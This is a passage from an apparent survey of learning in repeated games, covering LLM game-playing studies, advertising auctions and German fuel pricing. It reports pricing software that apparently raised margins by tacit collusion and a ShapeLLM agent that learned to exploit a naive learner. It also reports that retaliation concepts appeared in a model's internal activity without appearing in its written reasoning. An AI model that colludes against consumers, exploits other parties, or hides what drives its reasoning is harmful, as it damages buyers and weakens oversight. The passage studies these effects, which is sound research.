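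Within a conversation, the prompt limits the agent's memory. Two of the studies below showed their models only the last ten rounds. If a model used ordinary fictitious play on those rounds in matching pennies, and its opponent switched from heads to tails, tails would outnumber heads in the prompt after six rounds, however long the run of heads had been. A short history helps the agent adapt quickly, but it also hides patterns that span more rounds than the prompt shows.

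The models in these studies range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.4. Their developers have since released newer models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Which learning rule fits

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the play of 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models collected between August and October 2025. In the first game, the inspection game, each player spent 150 rounds as the employee against a computerised employer. The employer followed the influence model with the same settings as in the experiment by Hsieh and colleagues.

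Three of the models played some games with a standard prompt and others with a prompt that first asked for a prediction of the employer's choice. Sohail and colleagues then fitted reinforcement learning, fictitious play and the influence model to each group's choices, along with a fixed equilibrium mix that involves no learning. The payoffs are in points or cents per round:

| Player | Payoff, standard prompt | Best-fitting rule | Payoff, prediction first | Best-fitting rule |
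|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Equilibrium mix (no learning) | 22.4 | Influence model |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | Reinforcement | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement | 27.8 | Influence model |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence model | Not tested | – |
| People | About 27 | Influence model | Not tested | – |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as people when it was asked the extra question, and GPT-5, which already reasons at length before it answers, did so without being asked.

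The reinforcement label means little here, so the table is weak evidence that asking models for a prediction moves them from the payoff-based family to the belief-based and strategic ones. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek's model worked in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%. When Sohail and colleagues simulated the reinforcement rule with its best-fitting settings, the simulated employees worked in 66% and 59% of rounds. The rule fit better than the alternatives but did not reproduce the models' behaviour. Both models shirked almost every time, so they were hardly learning by any rule.

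The rules that won in the prediction-first games mostly passed the same test. The influence model reproduced GPT-5's payoff and the share of rounds in which it worked, but the model changed action in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

Better forecasts can explain only part of the gain from asking the models for a prediction. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, but DeepSeek's model did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, and their payoffs still rose by 7 and 8 cents a round, respectively. More likely, the question stopped the models from repeating one action. An employee who always shirks, for example, is easy for a learning employer to predict. Across the eight groups of players, those that switched actions more often also earned more (correlation 0.74).

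It is also unclear how much of the choice the models made themselves. According to the methods section, the model makes a prediction and then chooses, but according to a figure caption, the prediction determines the choice. If the caption is right, the models also didn't have to work out the best reply to what they predicted.

There is less evidence about each model than the number of runs suggests. Sohail and colleagues found that runs of the same model with the same prompt hardly differed from one another. Fifty runs of GPT-4.1 are more like one person playing fifty times than like fifty people, and they cannot show how another prompt would change the result.

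### Opponents who reason more deeply

The second game was rock–paper–scissors, played for 40 rounds against a program at reasoning level 0, 1 or 2, where each level plays to beat the one below. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. Each person played against all three programs in turn, while each model run played against only one.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against every program, and it was the only player that did better as the opponent's level rose. Its average score rose by about 0.06 per level, while the average fell by 0.03 for people and by 0.23 for DeepSeek's model. Asking DeepSeek's model for a prediction halved its decline but did not significantly change its overall score.

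To see whether players adjusted their own depth, Sohail and colleagues used a rule that infers the opponent's level from past play, much like the Bayesian method described earlier. By this measure, GPT-5 most often played one level above its opponent against each of the three programs. For people and DeepSeek's model, this pattern was clear only against the level 0 program.

This is weaker evidence of deeper reasoning than it first appears, for two reasons. The analysis excluded 45% of rounds because the fitted rule did not favour any one level in them. In the remaining rounds, GPT-5 runs that were at the right level more often did not score significantly higher (a correlation of 0.12), so estimated depth predicts little of the variation in score between runs.

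The conditions also favoured the models. GPT-5 had no time limit and could read the last ten rounds in its prompt, whereas people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds.

### Letting a computer write the learning rule

Fitting a list of rules can only find the best rule on the list. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, instead searched for rules using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs, a computer scores them, and the language model revises the better ones. A program scored well if it was simple and gave high probability to moves that were not used to fit it. The search began with a program that plays each move a third of the time.

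The data came from rock–paper–scissors games of 300 rounds against 15 opponent programs. Some followed a pattern 90% of the time, as in the experiment analysed by Cross and colleagues. Others adapted by predicting the player's next move from earlier sequences and countering it. The researchers had records of 411 people and added 20 games against each opponent by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights.

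Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 beat the patterned opponents more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. People reached a similar win rate later in the game. Neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the most complicated pattern. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, possibly because it handled the growing history badly.

For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. All the programs combine two of the families. One part learns from payoffs, and for every player except GPT OSS 120B it is a Q-learner whose state is both players' last moves, with 27 attractions. The other part forecasts the opponent's next move from past moves, which is belief-based. The players differ mostly in this second part:

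| Player | What the forecasting part keeps |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | 3 numbers: how often the opponent plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 9 numbers: how often each move follows each other move |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 numbers |

If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each move appears a third of the time, so counting moves doesn't help predict the next one. A player who counts which move follows which can soon predict every move. A player who only counts moves can still learn to beat the cycle through the payoff-based part, but has to try different replies in each situation first. This would fit the finding that people caught up with the stronger models late in the game.

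The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also uses forgone payoffs, as EWA does when δ is above 0. But EWA predicted every kind of player less well than AlphaEvolve's best programs did, even when it had separate attractions for each history of two rounds.

A program found for one player can also be refitted to another, which gives a rough measure of how similar the two players are. Among the Gemini models and GPT 5.1, each model's program predicted the other models' play almost as well as its own model's play. The program for people predicted every model's play less well than that model's own program did, so a language model is a poor substitute for a person in this game.

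Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about the models' behaviour and do not claim that the models compute anything similar. They disclose that Google employed all of them during the study. This is a potential conflict of interest because Google makes two of the models, and its Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs.

All the programs predict the opponent's next move from its past moves and ignore how the opponent might be reasoning about the player. In the earlier numbering, this makes them level-1 players at most, which is hard to reconcile with the result that GPT-5 adjusted to opponents as high as level 2. The models differ slightly, but so do the tasks. Brockbank and Vul ran the games with people in an earlier experiment and told them that the opponent's strategy was fixed. Wang and colleagues based the models' prompts on those instructions, which give a player little reason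 to think about an opponent's beliefs. Many of the opponents had no beliefs, but the adaptive ones did anticipate the player. A player who reasoned one level further could have exploited them fully, though none of the players was good at this.

In both studies, the stronger models behave most like belief-based learners, with payoff-based learning mixed in. Neither study establishes that they are strategic learners. Models' behavior can change quickly, since in an earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played a ten-round version of the game no better than at random, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

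### Using a belief and finding one

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested the forecasts and beliefs directly. Their game is equivalent to matching pennies. The seeker (Even) wins by matching the opponent's action, and the hider (Odd) wins by choosing a different one. The main opponents are Bayesian learners like those Devaine and colleagues built, at levels 0 to 2. Because the opponent is a program, the researchers know the probability *q* that it will play heads in each round and its own estimate *b* of how likely the model is to play heads. Nobody knows either value for a human opponent.

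This lets them measure payoff, forecasts of *q* and reports of *b* separately. This matters because a player can choose well with a bad forecast. If Odd will show heads with a probability of 0.9, Even should show heads, and will do so whether its forecast is 0.9 or 0.51. The payoff is the same, though the second forecast is off by 0.39.

In the first test, GPT-5.4 received the opponent's exact rules and tracked the opponent's state on its own. Its value for *q* was within 0.001 of the true value in 52 of 54 decisions, so it can do a level-2 learner's calculations when someone explains them.

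Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent from the history of play, and did much worse. The table gives average squared errors over 24 matches of ten rounds:

| What GPT-5.4 reported | Its error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of *q* alone | 0.064 | 0.019 for a predictor trained on this task |
| Forecast of *q*, after reporting *b* | 0.059 | 0.019 for the same predictor |
| The opponent's belief *b* | 0.027 | 0.013 for a constant guess |

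Having GPT-5.4 report the opponent's belief before forecasting made no reliable difference to the forecast, and the reported beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. The trained predictor's results show that the history contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, although that predictor had learned from many similar games.

Xie and colleagues then supplied the correct *b* in 54 decisions from six matches. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of them (96.3%), compared with 36 (66.7%) when it received its own earlier estimate of *b*. It also chose worse with beliefs taken from other matches than with the correct ones, so its choices depended on the content of the belief and not just on having one.

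They also measured expected regret for a single round. Unlike ordinary regret, it compares the chosen action with the best reply to the probability the opponent was really using in that round. A correct choice has no regret, and a wrong one costs

$$4\,\big|q-\tfrac12\big|.$$

If Odd shows heads 70% of the time, Even earns an average of 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails, so choosing tails lowers Even's average payoff by 0.8. GPT-5.4's average regret per round was 0.19 lower with correct beliefs than with its own estimates (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27).

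Using the supplied belief may not require much reasoning. If Odd expects heads from Even, Odd will lean towards tails, so Even should show tails. One line of instructions covers this for opponents at any level. The sample is also small, and the six matches used recorded histories, so GPT-5.4's choices could not affect what the opponent did next. Even so, the gap between 66.7% and 96.3% shows that GPT-5.4's weakness is in finding the belief rather than acting on it.

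The earlier finding that GPT-5's choices fit the influence model does not show that it was tracking its opponent's beliefs. Its successor, GPT-5.4, tracked an opponent's beliefs badly when researchers could check.

Asking for a prediction also did not always help in live play. Xie and colleagues asked some models to name the opponent's strategy, its next action and their own best reply before choosing. Against the level-2 opponent, GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider but had no detectable gain as the seeker. Against an opponent who repeats winning actions and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider than when it simply chose an action. The Qwen comparisons used older runs with somewhat different prompts, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

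The extra questions can fail when a model does not act on its own answer. In an archived test, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B named the correct reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds as the seeker, but in 959 as the hider. It seems to have chosen the opposite of what it predicted in most rounds in both roles.

### How a model loses a correct belief

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used this written reasoning to follow a belief as it formed. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0.

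The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the kind of opponent it faced and one about what it would do. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The "grim" opponent cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before and after reasoning |
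|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability that the model would cooperate, which is the best action. The model identified tit-for-tat only about half the time, and it increasingly mistook it for a player who always defects as the game went on. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, the model had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it.

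The model's own play made the mistake hard to correct. Tit-for-tat copies the last action, so if the model defects for eleven rounds, the ten rounds in its prompt contain only mutual defection. An opponent who always defects would have produced the same record. The model could distinguish the two by cooperating once. It would earn 0 instead of 1 in that round, and tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next. The model rarely reconsidered in this way, and fewer of its sentences expressed confusion as the rounds went by, whether its belief was right or wrong.

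The model chose well against the random and grim opponents without knowing which opponent it faced. It tended to defect when unsure, and defecting is the best choice against a random player and, once the model has defected, against grim. As in matching pennies, choosing well is poor evidence that the model has an accurate belief about its opponent.

The timing suggests that beliefs guided the choices. The probability for the opponent's type settled 29% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected and 88% of the way through when it played tit-for-tat, while the decision didn't settle until 98%. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse.

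Reading only a model's written reasoning may miss some of what affects its decisions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that translates the model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. In about 71% of rounds, words for punishment or retaliation appeared in this translation but not in the written reasoning. The standard was loose, because a word counted if it ranked among the top 20 candidates anywhere in a long text. The findings also come from one fairly small model.

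### Training a model to play better

Training can improve a model's results without improving its forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games labelled with the best reply in each round. Its average payoff per match against the level-2 opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, it earned +1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. A related version, trained to give its prediction as well as its action, still forecast *q* with an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering one half.

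Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct predictions and replies, had similarly narrow results. As the seeker, the trained model earned 38 points per match against the opponent that repeats winning actions, winning about 88% of rounds. It about broke even against the level-2 opponent and lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. The model had no matching test before this training, so some of the difference between opponents may have existed already.

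Another version of Qwen2.5-7B learned to forecast *q* directly. With a description of the opponent's type and settings, its error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. In new matches without the description, the error was about four times as high as with it. The model had learned how a known kind of opponent behaves, but not how to recognise which kind it was facing. Leaving the description out of half the training examples cut the error on unidentified opponents by 32%, though it made forecasts of the simplest opponent worse.

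The trained models so far faced opponents that adapted within the game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* studies an opponent whose weights also change, and a model that learns to exploit this. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. In the paper's method, ShapeLLM, one player is a naive learner that updates its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, trains on its total payoff across several games, as in M-FOS. Here it plays five games and updates its weights only after the last.

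The shaper does not see the learner's weights or payoffs during play beyond what the game's rules reveal. Its prompt contains the last round and a count of how often each combination of actions has occurred, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The learner sees only the last round. After training, the pairs earned the following average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
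|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected, and earned far less than the payoff of 1 it could have earned by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Learners that started out less cooperative needed a longer steady phase, but the shaper exploited them almost as fully. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the earlier rounds did not lead it to exploit its opponent in this way, so the shaper's extra information alone cannot explain the exploitation.

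The matching pennies result is striking because no opponent can win steadily against a learner with vanishing regret. By the end of training, the two players matched on heads and on tails equally often, so the shaper showed each side about half the time. The learner would have broken even by always showing the same side. Its regret was therefore about 0.99 per round, close to the highest possible against an opponent who balances the two sides. Evidently, an agent that updates its weights to raise its own payoff can still have high regret.

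Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives a high payoff only if both players do it, while hunting hare gives a smaller but safe payoff. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, but every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The researchers also tested a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs. The naive learner came to cooperate too, and earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.

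These experiments used one very small model that answered with a single letter. A larger model might notice the exploitation, and a model that can talk to its opponent might influence that opponent more, or in other ways. This form of shaping works only if the victim trains on the games it plays. An agent whose weights stay fixed retains nothing about an opponent after the conversation ends, so an opponent can exploit it only within that conversation. A company that later trains its agent on records of those conversations would remove this protection.

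### Do reasoning agents reach equilibrium?

Kang argues that language-model agents can approach a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game without any special training. The proof adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that do not always pick the best reply. Kang assumes that they instead sample an opponent strategy from their beliefs and respond to it. An agent that believes its opponent is playing tit-for-tat with 80% probability and constant defection with 20% would respond to tit-for-tat about 80% of the time and to constant defection the rest. As evidence accumulates, the agent samples the opponent's actual strategy almost every time, so its play comes close to a best reply.

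The argument assumes that the agent's initial beliefs allow for the opponent's real strategy, that the agent updates those beliefs by Bayes's rule, and that it plans for the rest of the game. An agent that only predicts the next action and replies to it may settle on an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. By this theory, the prediction-first prompt that raised payoffs in the inspection game would not be enough to sustain cooperation.

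The theorem also excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors and matching pennies, so it does not apply to most of the games in the experiments above. It does cover the prisoner's dilemma, but there the results of Tirapongprasert and colleagues count against the assumption about updating, because their model often abandoned a correct belief about tit-for-tat and settled on a wrong one. A more capable model might not do so, but GPT-5.4's poor reports of its opponents' beliefs suggest that scale alone has not solved the inference problem.

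Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B play against itself in five games, from the prisoner's dilemma to competing sales promotions, and reports that the results agree with the theory. The agent that met the theory's conditions used a procedure for sampling opponent strategies and comparing plans. This is evidence that a designer can add such reasoning to a model, and weaker evidence that a model does it unprompted. Self-play also makes the theory's condition on beliefs easier to meet than play against an unfamiliar competitor would.

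Even if the theorem applies, it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Constant defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and so is cooperation backed by a credible threat if the players are patient enough. For two sellers, defection corresponds to competitive prices and cooperation to collusive ones.

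## Records from auctions and markets

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the payoffs and often chose one player's learning rule. Researchers studying real auctions and markets usually see only what the agents did. Companies keep their algorithms secret, and outsiders rarely know what a customer is worth to a bidder or what a product costs a seller. Most of the studies below therefore work out the agents' payoffs from their actions by assuming something about how well the agents learn.

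### Inferring a bidder's value from low regret

When someone enters a query, the search engine auctions the advertising slots next to the results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The search engine ranks the ads by bid multiplied by a score for each ad, and an advertiser whose ad gets a click pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If an advertiser values a click at $v$, gets $x$ clicks and pays $p$ in total, it earns $vx - p$. The search engine's records contain $x$ and $p$ but not $v$.

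Economists traditionally inferred $v$ by assuming that the bidders had reached equilibrium and finding the value that would make the observed bid a best reply. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, considered this unrealistic in a market where advertisers launch new campaigns every day. They assumed only that the bidder had low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned it much more over the whole period. Since they didn't know how low the regret was, they looked for every pair of value and regret consistent with the bids.

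Suppose two advertisers take part in similar auctions, and each could have made the same low or high bid every time. The results per 100 searches are:

| | Clicks | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First advertiser's actual bids | 10 | 10 |
| Second advertiser's actual bids | 10 | 14 |
| Always the low bid | 6 | 4 |
| Always the high bid | 14 | 20 |

Let $r$ be the regret in dollars per 100 searches. For the first advertiser, each alternative bid gives one linear constraint:

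$$10v - 10 \ge 6v - 4 - r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \ge 1.5 - \tfrac{r}{4},$$

$$10v - 10 \ge 14v - 20 - r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le 2.5 + \tfrac{r}{4}.$$

If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth between 1.50 and 2.50 dollars to it, because compared with the low bid, it bought four extra clicks at 1.50 dollars each and passed up another four at 2.50 dollars each. If its regret could be as high as 2 dollars, the range widens to between 1 and 3 dollars.

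The second advertiser paid more for the same number of clicks, perhaps because it bid high when competition was strong and low when it was weak. Its constraints are $v \ge 2.5 - r/4$ and $v \le 1.5 + r/4$, which no value satisfies unless $r$ is at least 2. When $r$ is exactly 2, the value must be 2 dollars per click. If the analyst needs a single estimate, a natural choice is the value consistent with the smallest possible regret.

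A real auction allows many more bids, and each adds another constraint of this kind. The analyst needs to know how many clicks each alternative bid would have won and what they would have cost. A search engine can estimate this from its records, but a rival advertiser usually cannot. Hartline notes that a similar method works without this information if the bidders experiment enough and the analyst knows the probabilities with which they do so.

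### What advertisers' bids show

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers' accounts on Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, because these advertisers probably used algorithms. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid for a particular ad and keyword. For each listing, the researchers calculated the smallest possible regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For the second advertiser above, that share is 25%, because it earned 6 dollars when either fixed bid would have earned 8.

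Nearly 30% of the listings in an account had almost no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative because bids that change with the market can beat every fixed bid. The other listings had regrets spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value per click.

Nekipelov and colleagues interpret low regret as a sign that bidding has settled, and high regret as a sign that the algorithm is still learning. In the two listings they show in detail, the one with higher regret was raising its bid during the week. But high regret could also mean that the value of a click changed during the week, since the method assumes that it stays the same. Low regret also does not prove that an algorithm is learning, because an advertiser who worked out a good bid once and never changed it would have no regret.

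Nobody outside these companies knows the true values, so the 60% figure is hard to check. The method can be tested in laboratory auctions, where the experimenter can assign the values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied it to 120 bidders and found that each bidder except one had a single value with the lowest regret. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti later refined the method by treating values with lower regret as more likely, and that their version predicted better than classical models in several experiments with people.

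### Predicting the next bid

Low regret alone does not determine what an advertiser will do next, because many learning rules achieve it. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, therefore combined estimated values with specific rules. They used two weeks of Bing data on thousands of bidders. For each bidder, they averaged the possible values, giving more weight to those with lower regret, and then forecast the bids with several rules, including:

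- **Best reply**: the bid that would have earned the most in the previous period, which is a form of Cournot's rule.
- **Follow the leader**: the bid that would have earned the most over all past periods, which corresponds to fictitious play.
- **Gradient learning**: the previous bid plus a small step in the direction that would have raised the last payoff, with the size of the step fitted to each bidder.

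In the first test, they forecast the last tenth of each bidder's bids. In the second, they fitted the rules to bids made at night and forecast daytime bids, on days when these were clearly higher. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid:

| Forecasting method | Last tenth of bids | Daytime bids |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Follow the leader | 23.8% | 16.8% |
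| Best reply | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Most accurate statistical model that ignores payoffs | 10.4% | 19.1% |

The first column is weak evidence that advertisers use gradient learning. The typical bidder's bids varied by only about 13% around their average, so a rule in which bids change slowly will predict them well whether or not the bidder follows it. A statistical model that ignored payoffs predicted slightly better. Payoffs helped with prediction when bids moved to a new level, but gradient learning and follow the leader were then almost equally accurate. The second test also relied on the normal difference between night and day, and bidders may respond differently to a change in the auction's rules.

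All these rules use estimates of what other bids would have earned, which search engines regularly report to advertisers. None of the rules is payoff-based or strategic, so this comparison cannot distinguish between the three families, though it is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing them in the field.

Noti and Syrgkanis also tested whether advertisers care about being seen as well as about profit from clicks. When they added a preferred level of visibility to the gradient rule, its average error in the first test fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, and its forecasts improved for 68% of bidders. If advertisers do care about being seen, some of what looks like regret may be profit they willingly give up for visibility.

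### Phone sellers and power companies

*Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys and Magnolfi, 2024) extends the approach used for advertising auctions to other games. It uses the fact that if every player's regret vanishes, the overall pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of actions from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Lomys and Magnolfi prove a version of this result for games with private information and use it to find all the costs consistent with the sellers' prices. Since the sellers may still be learning, the method allows for some remaining regret, based on theoretical bounds on how fast it shrinks.

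They applied this to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They estimated that these sellers charged an average of 21 to 51 dollars above cost per phone, a smaller markup than that of a company that buys and resells phones itself.

The estimate relies on the assumption that the sellers have low regret. But sellers who keep prices high for fear of a price war have high regret, like the cooperating players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An analyst who assumes low regret would attribute their high prices to high costs and underestimate their profits. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend the method mainly for markets with many sellers, where collusion is less of a concern.

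In *Just Starting Out*, Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018) studied a new UK market in which companies sold a service that helps keep the electricity grid's frequency stable. The companies initially knew little about demand or how their rivals would behave. Over six years, prices settled at a level consistent with equilibrium. Before that, models of fictitious play and adaptive learning predicted the companies' behaviour better than an equilibrium model did. This is evidence that the companies were learning and that a belief-based rule can describe a real market, but it does not show that fictitious play would predict behaviour better than a payoff-based rule.

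### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a government agency, which gives researchers an unusually complete record. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but there is no public list of adopters. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices.

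Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the four measures they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each station and measure, the researchers found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

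Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new software, but its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%.

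The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and the rise was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an early draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), margins in two-station markets rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, if both stations adopted, and did not change if only one did. This is evidence that the software affected competition, because better demand forecasts should also have helped a station that adopted alone.

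In the draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues suggest that the software needed this time to learn to collude. But the simulated Q-learners that started from scratch would have needed decades, so the software would have had to learn much faster or start with something useful already learned. Clark and Ershov note that such software first trains on past data. The draft's data end in December 2018, only about six months after margins began to rise in a typical market.

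Once all the stations in a market had adopted, they also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A fast response makes undercutting less profitable, so a short adaptation lag can help keep prices high. The researchers used response speed as one measure to identify adopters, which partly explains the faster responses but not why stations reacted differently to cuts and increases.

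The results also depend on how accurately the researchers identified adopters. The 2021 draft used three measures, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average margin increase of 9%. Both versions found higher margins only where there was competition, but they must classify many stations differently. If a brand changed its pricing policy at all its stations in 2017, that could also have caused both the sudden changes and the higher margins, with or without new software. The draft partly addressed this by predicting adoption from the quality of local broadband, which most of the software needs, and obtained similar but somewhat larger estimates.

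Margins can change by similar amounts for other reasons. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) studied a new German fuel-pricing rule that led stations to make one large price increase a day, at noon. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre in the weeks around the rule's introduction on 1 April 2026, although the effect faded over time. Comparing adopters with other stations would remove the effect of a national change like this one, but not the effect of a change limited to some brands or areas.

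Even if the software did raise margins, the prices do not show what kind of learner it was. A Q-learner that keeps track of its rival's last price could learn from its own payoffs alone to match price cuts. A strategic learner might match them to teach the rival that undercutting does not pay. A programmer could also write price matching into the software. The records also do not show whether competing stations used the same program, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey stations about which software they use.

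## Telling from behaviour how an agent learns

To identify an agent's learning rule, such as the one behind the German fuel prices, an observer needs rounds in which the candidate rules predict different actions. The observer can wait for such rounds or create them by changing the game or the opponent's play.

### Comparing rules by likelihood

Once its parameters are set, a learning rule gives every action in the next round a probability based on the play so far. The likelihood of a record under a rule is the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to the actions the agent actually took. To compare rule X with rule Y, the observer adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

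$$L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{p^X_t(a_t)}{p^Y_t(a_t)}.$$

If the two rules seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds of X against Y after $T$ rounds are $e^{L_T}$ to 1. $L_T$ is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose X is the true rule and gives one of two actions a probability of 0.7 in every round, while Y gives each action 0.5. The action that X favours occurs in 70% of rounds and adds ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336, each time. The other action subtracts 0.511. The average gain per round is

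$$0.7 \times 0.336 - 0.3 \times 0.511 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence, which takes about 56 rounds to collect. Over so few rounds, luck could easily leave the odds as low as 5 to 1 or as high as 1,800 to 1, and about one record in twenty would favour the wrong rule.

The observer also has to estimate each rule's parameters. A rule with more parameters can fit chance events better, so analysts either penalise it or test it on rounds left out of the fitting. Sohail and colleagues compared six rules on GPT-5's games of rock–paper–scissors, and a rule with three parameters won. A five-parameter rule, in which the player infers the opponent's level of reasoning, fitted the choices equally well but lost because of the penalty for its extra parameters.

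### When different rules predict the same play

The number of rounds needed rises steeply as the two rules' predictions get closer:

| True rule's probability for one action | Rival's probability | Nats per round | Rounds for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.082 | 56 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 23,000 |

In the earlier example where Even lost a penny with heads, the Q-learner then showed heads 43% of the time and the fictitious player 35%. If Even is a fictitious player, a round like that yields on average about 0.011 nats of evidence that Even is one rather than a Q-learner, so it would take over 400 such rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1.

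Near a mixed equilibrium, the record of play contains almost no information about the learning rule. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, show why for EWA, using a version of matching pennies in which a win pays 4 and a loss pays 0. After a win, the learner leans towards its last action in proportion to its sensitivity $\lambda$. After a loss, it leans towards the other action in proportion to $\lambda\delta$, because it counts only a fraction $\delta$ of the 4 it missed. An observer can estimate both reactions and divide the second by the first to get $\delta$, which separates reinforcement from belief learning. But a player who tosses a fair coin every round shows neither reaction, so its play is consistent with any $\delta$. Ichimura and Bracht note that Camerer and Ho had also concluded that their matching-pennies data did not distinguish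 reinforcement from belief learning.

The problem is worse if the learner counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Missing a penny with one coin then always means winning it with the other, so $u(\text{tails}, b) = -u(\text{heads}, b)$. Whichever coin Even showed, the EWA update changes the difference between the attractions of heads and tails by

$$\frac{(1+\delta)\,u(\text{heads}, b_t)}{N_t}.$$

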